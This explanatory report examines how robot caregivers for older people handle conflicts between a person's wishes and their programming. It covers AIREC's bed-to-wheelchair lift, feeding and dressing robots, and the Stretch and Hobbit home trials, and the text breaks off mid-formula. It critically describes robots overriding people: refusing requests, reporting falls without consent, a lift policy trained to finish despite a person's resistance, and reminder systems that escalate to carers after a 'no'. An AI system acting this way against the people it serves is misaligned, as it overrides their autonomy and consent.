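# Robot caregivers for older people: what competence requires, and what happens when a person's wishes conflict with the robot's programming

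## What robot caregivers do, and what it means for one to be competent

A robot caregiver does part of the work of looking after a person, such as lifting, fetching, reminding, monitoring or keeping company. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, grouped robots for older people by purpose: assisting the person or their carers, monitoring health and safety, and providing companionship. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) point out in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* that care robots have no common shape or set of abilities. Paro, a furry robot seal that moves its tail when someone strokes it, and a cart that drives itself around a hospital with sheets and medicines are both care robots.

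A socially assistive robot helps through talk, prompts and company rather than physical force. A prompt is a reminder or suggestion that nobody requested at that moment. Like most robot caregivers, a socially assistive robot works from a care plan, which is the set of goals and tasks that professionals, family or the older person have given it. The person may ask for something the plan omits or forbids. An override occurs when the robot acts against the person's instruction or refuses to carry it out.

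### Why people build them, and where they work in 2026

Populations are ageing while care services struggle to find staff, and supporters of "carebots" hope that machines can make up for part of the shortage. The University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025) discusses this hope alongside worries that robots could displace human care, damage human relationships, be unsafe or costly, or fail to do what their promoters promise.

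At the end of 2025, more than 320 million people in China, 23 percent of the population, were 60 or older (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026, *How large is China's companion robot market?*). *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) cites a forecast that the country will be short of more than five million care workers within five years. Shenzhen Nursing Home began bringing in robots in 2019. By August 2026, its machines were leading tai chi, playing Chinese chess and reciting poetry, and a wheeled humanoid was delivering supplies, folding clothes and tidying tabletops. In a home in Wuzhen, a robot brings residents their meals, and a mobile shower system (not strictly a robot) lets one carer bathe a bedridden person, a job that used to take two. These accounts come from state media, rely on what managers and manufacturers told reporters, and include no measured effects on residents.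 An industry analyst whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought that large-scale practical use was still at a development stage.

In September 2026 a research institute at South Korea's Kyung Hee University surveyed 104 people aged 65 or over living in the community about care robots, and The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reported the results. Respondents most wanted safety functions. Checks during toilet use and bathing were wanted by 32.7 percent, and help with getting to the bathroom at night by 30.8 percent. Their concerns were that robots would be difficult to use (41.3 percent), that a robot would touch their body (31.7 percent), and that fewer people would visit (29.8 percent). The institute also surveyed 115 nursing home workers, who rated moving people as their heaviest work, at 72.3 points out of 100. Of these workers, 39.1 percent wanted a robot that would walk with a resident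 and prevent falls. The samples are small, but the two groups' answers conflict, because the help that staff want most involves the touch that nearly a third of the older respondents worried about.

The institute presented these figures at a forum in October 2026, where researchers from Japan and the United States described work on bodily care. Tamon Miyake of Waseda University reported on humanoid robots that change a person's posture and help with dressing. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a study that placed a feeding robot in a home for a month. South Korea's health ministry said it would move in steps from smart-home pilots to supplying care robots, with public support such as vouchers. In China, eight government bodies issued a guideline in December 2025 whose aims include connecting care robots with medical technology and smart homes. Robots that talk, entertain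 and carry things are used daily in some care homes, but those that handle a person's body are still mostly found in research.

### Autonomy, independence and related terms

For an older person, autonomy means making their own choices and acting on them. Engineers also use the word for a machine that runs without a human operator. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) examines this double meaning. "Self-operating" is a clearer word for the machine.

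Independence is being able to carry out one's choices without much help from others. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, distinguish it from autonomy with the example of a sailor. A man who chooses a life at sea, but can only live it if a shipping company hires him, has made an autonomous choice, but he would need his own boat to be an independent sailor. Many frail people can similarly decide when to get up and where to go, but need someone else's physical help to do so. A robot could provide that help instead and make them more independent, but it could also reduce their autonomy if it lifted and fetched only on a timetable set by others.

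Enablement means helping a person keep or regain an ability by having them use it. Convenience can work against this. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, give the example of a nursing home resident who has a robot turn on the light. She may like the service, but relying heavily on such help could reduce her mental stimulation and gradually erode her autonomy. An enabling robot would have her turn on the light herself, even if she didn't want to.

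Zhong and Schmiedel defined wellbeing to their interviewees as good physical and mental health. This definition does not include whether a person's life goes as they would choose, so a robot can improve someone's wellbeing in this sense by doing things they object to.

Decision-making capacity is a person's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Someone who is unable to decide about selling a house may still be able to decide about lunch. Age, slowness and ordinary forgetfulness do not remove this capacity. Sorell and Draper observe that nobody takes choices away from a forgetful or injured forty-year-old, and they see no reason to treat an older person with the same difficulties differently. They rank autonomy first among six values for the design of robot caregivers.

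### Competence as care ethics describes it

A robot can lift people safely and still care for them badly. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* contrasts with theories based on duty or on consequences, gives a fuller account of good care. Robot ethicists most often use the version developed by the political theorist Joan Tronto. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, describes four phases of care that she and Berenice Fisher identified. Tronto attached a moral quality to each phase: recognising a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for meeting it (responsibility), doing the physical work (competence), and evaluating how well the work met the need (responsiveness).

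A carer might notice that a resident is cold, decide to act, wrap a blanket round him without pulling on his sore shoulder, and then check whether he has warmed up. She can fail at any of these steps. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, stresses that a carer who sees the need and feels responsible for it can still give poor care if she delivers it clumsily or ignores the patient's experience.

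Tronto also warns of paternalism, which she defines as the carer's assumption that they know better than the receiver what the receiver needs. She writes that an institution that treats needs as fixed is "likely to be mistaken and to inflict harm". This danger applies directly to programmed care, because the needs recorded in a robot's care plan stay fixed until somebody edits them.

Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's scheme into a method for designers, first in *Designing Robots for Care* (2012) and then for a wider range of machines in *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016). An ethicist first studies a care practice without the robot, recording who does what and how the four qualities appear in it. The team then describes the same practice with the robot, compares the two, and recommends changes to the robot's design or use. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe illustrate the result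 with an imagined robot that collects urine samples from children on chemotherapy, a job that exposes nurses to toxic drug residues. The robot drives itself to the room but needs a nurse to confirm that she is there before it goes in. The nurse decides what happens once the robot has the sample, and she remains responsible for the whole job, including the hazardous part that the robot does.

Van Wynsberghe replaces responsiveness with reciprocity, a two-way exchange in which the person receiving care takes an active part. Even a cow that walks up to a milking robot to relieve its swollen udder meets this requirement, because the cow acts with intention and the robot responds. Van Wynsberghe says a patient in a coma does not meet it, but insists that such a patient still deserves care. By the same reasoning, the method might not cover people with very advanced dementia, who are among those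 for whom families and institutions most often look for help.

Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott call van Wynsberghe's approach influential, but in 2024 *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported that no known empirical study had followed the method. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that the framework assumes the four qualities, together with close attention to context, will settle any conflict between values. It is not obvious that they will. If close attention shows that a woman wants to stay in bed, and the responsibility written into her plan is to get her up, the four qualities provide no rule for choosing between the two.

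For a robot caregiver, competence therefore has to cover more than the physical work that Tronto's term picks out. It means doing a care task safely, reading the person's need correctly, and judging when and how to act. Turned into tests for a particular machine, the four qualities yield these questions:

1. Can the robot do the task safely?
2. Does it notice and understand what the person wants?
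3. Can it judge when the request and the care plan differ?
4. Does it adjust to the person's response?

Safety is harder to specify than it sounds because it depends on what the task is. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe lifting a patient in two ways: as transport, which means raising a body at the right angle, speed and force and setting it down in a wheelchair, and as an encounter between two people, in which the carer also makes eye contact, checks the patient's condition and earns trust. They regard both descriptions as legitimate and would let the older person choose. Someone who only wants to get to the toilet may well prefer the robot.

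The second question is about wants, whereas van Wynsberghe ties care to needs. She defines a need as something a person must have to survive or be well, such as water, but not beer. This distinction helps designers decide which machines count as care robots. It is less useful when a robot is caring for someone, because a robot that attended only to needs would have to follow somebody's theory of what is good for that person, and Tronto's warning about paternalism would fully apply.

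Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews about a planned nursing home robot show how much judgement a simple request can demand. The robot would find a resident, remind them about a therapy session and accompany them there. The interviewees were residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion when a resident declined to go, but all agreed that a refusal should finally stand. As one relative put it, "It should motivate but not decide." A therapist explained that staff usually try at least twice and sense whether a resident is wavering or has decided, and doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. Asked whether a resident might walk back alone afterwards, one carer put safety first, because some residents cannot assess the danger. The study was small and the service was only planned, so the findings show what people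 thought was right, not how a robot performed. They suggest that no single rule, such as "always obey" or "always protect", would satisfy everyone involved in even this one task.

Responsibility is the hardest quality to transfer to a machine. Kimani argues that robots rearrange the moral work of care without taking on any responsibility, substituting sensing for attentiveness, oversight for responsibility, optimisation for competence, and adaptive feedback for responsiveness. Even if this is right, a robot can still be expected to detect when an instruction conflicts with a plan, and then to comply, ask, or bring in a person who can answer for the decision.

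Kimani's example shows why the last of the four questions needs care. A robot plays soothing sounds to an agitated person with dementia, the person grows calm, and everyone takes the calm as proof of good care. The robot has adjusted its behaviour to a signal, but that signal may not show whether it met the need behind the agitation. If pain caused the agitation, the robot has suppressed the person's only way of telling anyone about it.

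### Four ways a wish and a program come apart

The simplest conflict arises when a robot refuses a command. Sharkey and Sharkey imagined a person telling a lifting robot to drop them over a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse even if the person has the mental capacity to decide, because it normally couldn't tell whether they did. In a more ordinary case, a robot might refuse to fetch a cup that its user could fetch herself, in order to encourage her independence. The justification for refusing is much weaker here, since nobody's life is at stake and the user has simply asked for help.

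Unwanted prompts cause a milder conflict that recurs all day. A robot may keep suggesting a walking frame to someone who would rather risk a week of bruises than use one. Sorell and Draper would let that person switch the prompts off, because younger adults take comparable risks without asking permission. An cites research in which some older people welcomed exercise reminders but insisted on being able to disable them.

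A robot can also do everything its user asks and then tell somebody else about it. The standard example is a robot that reports a fall to a daughter or a medical service when the person wants to keep it private. Sorell and Draper say such a report may sometimes be right, but they would normally require permission before information leaves the house. People care about what the robot reports as well as whether it reports. One older participant in a study that An describes said, "I'd like agents to tell whoever that I'm a happy person."

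A robot can fail to meet a person's wishes without refusing a command or sending a message, because it was never built to provide what the person asks for. For example, a resident on the way to therapy may feel dizzy and want an arm to lean on, but the robot beside him can only talk. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow objects that other people's design choices can shape older people's options, which he sees as a failure of respect. This conflict is easy to miss because a log of the robot's commands and refusals may not show it. It can also extend to the choice between a robot and a human caregiver. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that once institutions have paid for robots on a large scale, economic pressure may lead them to use the robots whatever the residents prefer, unless someone protects the option of human care.

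### Who sets the program

An instruction that conflicts with a person's wishes may have come from any of several parties. The maker decides what the robot can sense and do, and chooses its default settings. A care provider adds tasks and a timetable. Family members, who often give unpaid care, may ask for alarms and reports. The older person can also shape the program, by changing settings or through daily habits that the robot records. Sorell and Draper wrote about Care-O-bot, a home robot that the European project ACCOMPANY adapted for older people living alone. Its designers started from the user's routine and gave the user's orders more authority than a visitor's.

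How much authority the person should have depends partly on where they live. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that older people in their own homes should decide what good care means, but they think individual preferences cannot always prevail in a nursing home, where many staff work under shared rules. Sorell and Draper, writing about people with mental capacity and only moderate physical disability, argue that any carer who claims a right to be told about an older person's decisions, or to veto them, must justify that claim. When the care consists in making someone do things unaided, they suggest that the answer may depend on what the person agreed to when the robot arrived. If Tronto is right that needs change, such an agreement would need regular revision. A woman who consented in spring to a robot that leaves her to dress herself may not have consented to the same treatment in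 a bad week the following winter.

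## Lifting a person from bed to wheelchair: the AIREC robot

Moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair is among the most physically hazardous jobs that care staff do, and a person who stays in bed too long can develop pressure injuries. The transfer is a demanding test of whether a robot can do a care task safely. In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported that a humanoid robot moved a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair with nobody helping during the lift, which they believe is a first.

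The group included researchers from the University of Edinburgh, Waseda University in Tokyo and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Their robot, AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), has a humanoid upper body on a base that rolls in any direction. Waseda's Sugano Laboratory, in *Is Coexistence Between Humans and Robots Possible?*, describes it as a general-purpose machine for household chores and customer service as well as welfare and medical work.

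### The lift, step by step

The team set up a replica bedroom with an adjustable hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg. It wore jeans and a jumper, and the researchers loosely wrapped its wrists and its knees together so its limbs would flop less.

AIREC slides one arm under the mannequin's back and the other under its legs. The robot lifts the mannequin, turns it 90 degrees while carrying it to the wheelchair, lowers it between the armrests and pulls its arms out. The team tried the wheelchair in two positions, and the robot used a different lifting strategy for each.

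These movements came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated transfers at once on one consumer graphics card and got competitive results in about an hour. In simulation, the trained program, called a policy, received the positions of the robot and the body 30 times a second and chose each joint's next small movement.

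The choice of score mattered a great deal. When it mainly rewarded getting the body to the chair, some versions of the policy threw the simulated person, and one carried them upside down by the ankles. The researchers added three kinds of guidance. One rewarded the robot for bringing points on its own body close to matching points on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. Another gave credit for progress towards the chair only while the robot kept the person in its arms, by multiplying the reward for progress by

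1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

Here d is the largest gap, in metres, between a hand or forearm and its matching point on the body, and k sets how sharply the value changes. The robot gets half the reward at a gap of 0.3 m and almost none if it throws the person. The last form of guidance was a rough path for the body to follow through the air, which the policy could abandon once it found a better one.

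The scheme accounted for comfort only through its matching points, which the researchers chose to make the transfer more comfortable. The score had no term for pain or skin pressure.

The team replayed movements recorded in simulation on the physical robot rather than running the policy live. They slowed the movements to a third of the training speed because the real motors behaved differently from the simulated ones, and the mismatch grew with speed. Under this open-loop control, the robot follows a fixed sequence without adjusting to what happens. If the mannequin had slipped five centimetres, the arms would have carried on unchanged. The furniture and the mannequin therefore had to be where the simulation had placed them. Even then, the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and Miller and colleagues do not say how many times each happened.

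AIREC halts automatically if a measure of its balance leaves a 12 cm square, or if the load or position error at a joint passes a limit. The joint limits frequently stopped the robot while it was lowering the mannequin into the chair, and the team could not directly overcome this. They say the demonstration is evidence that the learned movement is physically possible, but does not validate the full system on real hardware.

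### Why body weight and reach matter

Torque is turning force, and a load produces more of it the further it is from the joint. Suppose two robot arms share a person of mass m equally, at a horizontal distance r from the shoulders, and each arm weighs 25 kg. If the arm's own weight acts at the same distance, which somewhat overstates its effect, each shoulder has to supply

torque = (m/2 + 25) × 9.81 × r

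in newton metres (Nm). At half a metre, the 15 kg mannequin requires about 159 Nm and a 50 kg person about 245 Nm. AIREC's shoulder motors have a rating of 220 Nm. Holding the same 50 kg person only 0.3 m away would cut the requirement to 147 Nm, but the robot has to reach over a mattress to pick someone up and reach down to a low seat to put them in it.

Miller and colleagues give a higher figure for the 50 kg person, about 375 Nm for each shoulder, which is roughly what the calculation gives if one shoulder bears the whole body. They put AIREC's maximum payload at about 35 kg. Whichever torque figure is right, the robot could not lift most adults. The people in their simulations weighed 11 to 33 kg, and an adult 155 cm tall who weighed 33 kg would be severely underweight.

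The researchers regard strength as an engineering problem, because stronger motors exist. They consider safety a more fundamental problem, because a typical neural network can't be guaranteed to move the robot safely when the situation changes slightly.

### RIBA lifted heavier people, with a carer beside it

Robots had lifted real people long before this. RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009) announced RIBA, which the Japanese research institute built with Tokai Rubber Industries to move people of up to 61 kg from bed to wheelchair and back. RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) described a successor that could lift up to 80 kg from bedding on the floor, a job that care staff did about 40 times a day on average. RIKEN said functional limitations had kept RIBA from going straight to market, and Tokai aimed to sell robots like RIBA-II in the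 near future. The next model, ROBEAR, was still experimental when RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) introduced it.

RIBA took its instructions from a carer. Mukai, Hirano and colleagues (2011) explain in *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA* that touch sensors on its arms detected the operator's guidance and helped control the lift. Hayashi writes in *Nursing Care Robot Lends a Helping Hand* that a carer was present at every transfer, with a hand on the person's back, talking to them. Miller and colleagues add that carers working with robots of that generation did parts of the job themselves, such as lifting the person's legs.

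AIREC's advance is that it can complete the sequence without a helper. Miller and colleagues argue that this could increase the autonomy of the person being moved, who at present can get up only when somebody is free to help. The argument is strong for people who lie awake waiting for the morning shift. But the carer working with RIBA could hear a person say "wait" and act on it, and AIREC had no substitute for that. Its policy also did not use touch sensing, which the researchers call imperative for future versions.

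Miller and colleagues defend using a humanoid rather than a robotic hoist, which might seem simpler. They argue that one humanoid could do many care tasks and go with a person to places where bedside equipment can't, such as an aircraft cabin. That is a reason to continue the research, but it gives a care home little reason to prefer a humanoid for moving people from bed to wheelchair today.

### Feeding, dressing and bathing

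Feeding robots have been tested more with their intended users than lifting robots have, partly because a forkful of food weighs so little. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe how six people with motor impairments used a robot arm to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. All six normally needed a caregiver's help to eat. One of them, Jonathan Ko, then used the arm at home for five days and ten meals, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). A trade report, ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently*, gives the robot's accuracy in the six-person study as about 80 percent.

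Small tests have also involved older people and care home residents. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes a test in which 11 older adults controlled Obi, a commercial feeding robot, by voice. The system was sometimes slow, and ambiguous commands led to movements the users hadn't intended. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), four residents with mobility limitations compared a new utensil with Obi's usual spoon.

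Dressing involves more contact. In the strongest recent result, *Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm pulled one sleeve of a vest, shirt or windbreaker up an arm of each of nine participants, who were not described as older or disabled. In 36 trials of their method, the robot got the sleeve on 89 percent of the time and covered 88 percent of the arm's length on average. Unlike AIREC's replayed lift, the robot corrected its path as the person moved. It coped fully with waving, but covered only half the arm when participants reached out to take an object. Participants also had to keep still until the sleeve was over the hand, which could be hard for someone with a tremor. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) used participants' large arm movements as a stand-in for tremors and spasms.

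Bathing lags behind both. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) reviews bathing robots that complete local parts of the job, in one case on medical manikins. It also warns that good scores on general handling tests do not imply safe, sustained contact with a soft human body. According to *Manip4Care* (2025), earlier bed-bathing systems assumed a motionless limb and could clean only one segment of an arm at a time, so somebody often had to reposition the arm by hand.

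### Stopping a lift that has already begun

The feeding robot shows how much control a person can have when stopping a robot does little harm, in this case leaving the user with a cold bite of food at worst. Nanavati and colleagues worked with a man with quadriplegia to list what might go wrong at a meal, including coughing, being drawn into a conversation and no longer wanting the bite. Users could change their minds at any time and pause the robot, send it back or redirect it through a web app that worked with their own assistive devices. They also had an emergency stop button within reach. As the fork approached the face, the robot abandoned the movement if it met more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple.

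Miller and colleagues don't describe any button, spoken command or other way for the person in AIREC's arms to stop or refuse the lift. A real person, unlike a mannequin, would need one, and might not be able to reach a button if a carer had wrapped their wrists together. Voice control wouldn't require their hands, but the delays and misunderstandings that the Obi users experienced would matter far more during a lift than during a meal.

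The right response to a stop command depends on how far the lift has got. While the mattress still supports the person, the robot can halt and slowly withdraw its arms. Once they are off the bed, halting leaves them suspended with the shoulder motors under full load, and cutting the power could drop them unless brakes lock the joints. Stopping during the descent into the chair may be worse still, because the person could be tilted, with a hip against an armrest and no firm support underneath. AIREC's joint limits, which protect its motors, frequently stopped it at this stage, and such a stop might leave the person stranded.

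When the robot is holding someone in the air, "stop" has to mean "put me down as soon as you safely can". To obey, the robot must work out whether the bed or the chair is safer and be able to get there from wherever it is. A replayed recording can't do this because it contains one route to one chair. A live policy might, but the training that Miller and colleagues describe rewarded delivery to the wheelchair and included no practice in turning back.

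The team's experience suggests that a remote human operator would not be a good fallback. An expert steering the robot with a high-fidelity puppet could not lift the mannequin reliably, because the mannequin slipped under its own weight faster than the expert could react. Until a robot can reverse its own lift, the safest arrangement is probably to have a carer at the bedside, as with RIBA.

Dressing poses a milder version of the same problem. Sun and colleagues ended a trial if the robot stalled for more than five seconds. But a person whose elbow is halfway down a sleeve is still attached to the robot by the cloth, so stopping would have to include letting go of the garment.

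### When the body resists

Miller and colleagues wanted the lift to withstand spasms and tremors, so in some simulations they pushed the person's chest at random moments with a force of 300 to 500 newtons. The policy trained this way held the body more tightly, wrapping one hand over the far shoulder and drawing the person against the robot's torso, although the score did not explicitly reward a firmer grip.

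This is a good result for preventing falls, but it is more troubling if the person wants the robot to stop. Somebody who panics and pushes to get free may produce much the same forces as a spasm, and the policy had no information to tell them apart. Training of this kind teaches a robot to complete the transfer despite resistance, whatever the reason for it.

A secure hold may still be right for the next few seconds, since a person who struggles in mid-air can fall, whatever the reason. But the destination should be open to change. A carer who felt a man go rigid in her arms would keep hold of him, ask what was wrong and quite possibly lower him back onto the bed. A robot that treated his stiffness purely as a disturbance would put him in the chair and record the transfer as successful.

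Stiffening might mean pain, fear, a neurological spasm or refusal, and a limp body doesn't prove that the person agrees. A person with decision-making capacity can resolve some of this uncertainty beforehand by describing their spasms and choosing a signal that means "take me back". One possible design would continue the lift only while the person squeezed a switch. Letting go would withdraw consent, but in mid-air the robot would have to respond with a controlled descent, and someone whose hand cramps would need a safe alternative to the switch. *PrioriTouch* (2025) has the related aim of adapting a robot's whole-arm contact to a user's preferences. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, participants rated afterwards whether the force had been appropriate. Such ratings can improve the next attempt, but they come too late to count as consent to the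 last one.

People with advanced dementia may not be able to agree on a signal, and may only be able to object by pulling away. The cautious rule is that the robot should stop and call a human carer if they resist at all before it takes their weight. This usually only delays getting up, which is a small harm compared with lifting a terrified person into the air, though the delay is worse for someone lying in a wet bed. Under this rule, the robot would never lift a man whose legs spasm at every touch. He would need his own threshold, set by people who know how he moves when he is willing to get up and when he isn't.

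## Robots living in people's homes: the Stretch and Hobbit trials

Refusing a spoken prompt carries none of the danger of trying to stop a robot while it is lifting someone. But a robot in the home gives prompts several times a day for months, usually with no researcher present, and the person's needs and opinions may change over that time.

Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the wheeled robot that rolls into his living room in Durham, New Hampshire, several times a day. It is a Stretch 4, made by Hello Robot, and Brian and his wife Brenda call it Robbie. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after Brian and had struggled to recruit enough home care workers. She emailed Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the nearby University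 of New Hampshire (UNH), to ask about robotic dogs. Begum was developing socially assistive robots for people with dementia.

### What the robot senses, asks and does

Robbie follows a care plan posted on the couple's wall. It covers exercise, meals, medicine, washing and the evening routine, and the robot also reminds Brian to drink water. At exercise time it asks whether he wants to start and tells him to answer yes or no. If he says yes, its screen switches from a face to a workout video. The robot uses its own cameras and sensors, along with others around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. Washing prompts, for example, start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom.

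In other households in the UNH project, the robot responds to different triggers. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) mentions a robot that suggested a walk with the participant's wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). Another family needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026) describes a robot that drove over and played a personalized instructional video when someone stood in front of the microwave long enough to suggest confusion. This help is enablement because the person still heats the food.

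Stretch 4 also has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. But O'Brien mentions only prompts and instructions in Brian's plan. An engineer was operating the robot that brought a colleague a drink at a UNH demonstration in April 2026. Downs found that the robot did not match a human carer in the two homes she studied, and recommended adding two-way communication and physical abilities.

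Brian says he can't remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot almost "set me free". Brenda no longer spends hours a day reminding him, and she can go out for groceries or a game of mahjong. The robot makes it easier for her to leave him for a short time, but it could not pick him up if he fell.

The evidence from other homes is encouraging but thin. The pilot involved five families, three fewer than the eight planned in NIH's *Effectiveness and adoption of a Smart home-based social assistive robot* (2022), the summary of the project's federal grant. *Feasibility of a Novel Socially Assistive Robot With Smart Sensing* (Arthanat, 2025) says that the families used the robot for three to six months. UNH (2026) reported in September that the system ran on its own without daily maintenance and that participants and carers liked it, but gave no figures for failures or refused prompts.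 A randomised trial with 60 pairs of carers and people with dementia is meant to follow. Downs found in preliminary results that the robot made carers feel less burdened, which is a benefit but doesn't show how the person receiving the prompts felt about being prompted.

### How the robot handles a "no"

O'Brien describes Brian saying yes to Robbie, but not what Robbie does when Brian says no. *An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots* (Gu, Begum and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, gives some idea by describing two default plans for a previous robot. In one, the robot reminds a person to take medicine and phones the carer if the person doesn't respond. In the other, it asks someone leaving the house at an unusual time, such as after 9 pm, to stay in. If that fails, it plays a video of the carer making the same request, then calls the carer and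 an emergency contact such as the police.

Planning software arranged these steps into a branching plan. At each branch the robot checks something, such as whether it has found the person or whether a sensor near the medicine has registered movement, and its goal is to reach a state defined as safe in the program. The paper describes what the robot does if it can't find the person or gets no response, but it describes no separate branch for someone who answers and declines, so saying "no" would probably lead to the same phone call as not responding.

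Carers could change either plan by filling in a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into new instructions. Eight family carers tried this after watching graduate students act out the plans. They commonly wanted the robot to help find a missing medicine bottle, and to call the police only if it couldn't reach the carer. None of the people they looked after took part, so the study tested how well a robot could adapt to carers' wishes.

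When the project won its grant in 2022, UNH planned for the robot to alert a remote carer after a few unsuccessful medicine reminders. In September 2026, UNH went further and said that the robot "ensures" people comply with its prompts, without explaining how. Since the robot talks and shows videos, UNH presumably means that it checks what the person did, repeats the prompt and contacts a carer.

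According to Sanborn, one participant in the pilot was initially interested in a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for walks, but later found it intrusive. Jing Wang, who studies the project's ethical side, said the reminder was starting to affect his sense of independence because he already knew he could manage. She says researchers and participants decide the robot's tasks together. That is a sensible way to handle a refusal, but it relies on a researcher being there to listen. If a family bought the robot, the older person would need another way to change the plan.

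A robot can also score worse in a trial because a person refused its advice. Downs's study scored the robot on how well it met the care team's goals, and she lists suitable footwear among the goals for one household. A man who rejects a reminder to change his shoes and walks in his old ones would lower the robot's score, even if he has made the choice he wanted.

It is often unclear whether an unanswered prompt is a refusal. In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) put reminder tablets in two homes of people with dementia. Users could answer "Done", "Do Later" or "Not Done". One household acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders in four weeks, and the other only 252 of 979 in eight weeks. In the second home, the carer had often scheduled reminders around an ideal routine, and the man sometimes did the task after the reminder had expired. He also became upset when the tablet prompted him about things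 he believed he had already done. His wife said that the reminders worked better for her than for him. A robot would have been wrong to treat all his missed reminders as refusals or all of them as forgetfulness.

Robbie limits the answer to yes or no, which makes speech recognition easier. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) found that when five people with dementia tried a prototype therapy robot, it frequently failed to understand them. But a robot that accepts only yes or no can't distinguish between "I've already done it", "not until my programme finishes" and "my knee hurts", which are all reasons not to exercise now but call for different responses.

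### Hobbit, and what has improved since

Hobbit was an earlier attempt to leave a self-operating robot in ordinary homes. In the mid-2010s, a European team lent it for three weeks each to 18 people aged 75 to 89 who lived alone, seven in Sweden, seven in Austria and four in Greece. The robot was 125 cm tall, with one arm, a touchscreen and a head that turned towards whatever it was looking at. It could patrol the home to check whether someone had fallen, call for help, pick things up from the floor, play the radio, lead exercises and give reminders. Participants had no script to follow. They used whichever functions they liked and set their own reminders, alone or with help.

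Hobbit's users most valued its ability to pick things up from the floor, but this function worked without difficulty on only 18 percent of the trials' 372 days. Speech and gesture control also disappointed them, so they relied more on the touchscreen. Navigation was much more reliable, with a service rate above 98 percent, although the team had to lay ramps over door thresholds as high as 25 mm, and some doorways were 60 cm wide, only 4 cm wider than the robot. Users grew less attached to Hobbit over the three weeks, mainly because of the faults. Their sense of safety, measured by a standard questionnaire on fear of falling, did not improve significantly (p = 0.265).

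In a survey of 113 older people before the Hobbit trials, 72.6 percent agreed that a robot should do only what they asked, yet 78 percent wanted reminders about appointments or phone calls. These answers are compatible if the person sets the reminders. The Hobbit team expected people to reject a robot that kept telling them to drink, even if they found it amusing in a single test. The team also recommended a remote "cancel" button that would stop whatever the robot was doing.

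Other robots of that period could do less without help. Caleb-Solly, Dogramadzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting Ability for Human Adaptation to Facilitate Improved Human-Robot Interaction and Acceptance*, tested one called Kompaï for two days in the home of a Dutch couple aged 84 and 90, with a researcher controlling it remotely. The wife said of its exercise programme, "I would never do those exercises." The researchers had hoped to run long trials with older people, but the robot wasn't stable or autonomous enough.

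Reliability in ordinary homes has improved since then. Soon after the 2022 grant, Begum told David Brooks, for his newspaper column *Granite Geek*, that robots were not ready to be left unmonitored in homes. By November 2025 her team had a prototype that ran by itself in people's homes, though graduate students maintained it. Robots are also getting better at finding things. Hello Robot's *Stretch Community News* (2026) describes a University of Bonn method that lets a Stretch robot locate objects someone has moved or put in a drawer, and cuts the time spent searching hidden spaces by 68 percent.

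The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hobbit, because prompting and playing videos are easier than picking objects up from the floor, the task Hobbit's users wanted most. Stretch is also not obviously cheaper. Hobbit's parts cost about €16,000, which its developers considered too expensive for its intended users, and Stretch 4 sells for nearly $30,000. In the thesis *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, Hobbit researcher Bajones (2023) still regarded adapting robots to individual users as an unsolved challenge.

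### How much control people want, task by task

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using a Stretch robot under four kinds of control. It could be self-operating with the manufacturer's program, self-operating after the user had taught it, driven remotely by a hired professional, or driven by the user. Participants watched a 90-second video and answered six questions about how much control they would feel they had in each case, on a scale from 1 to 5. A statistical model of the answers gave

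rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250R

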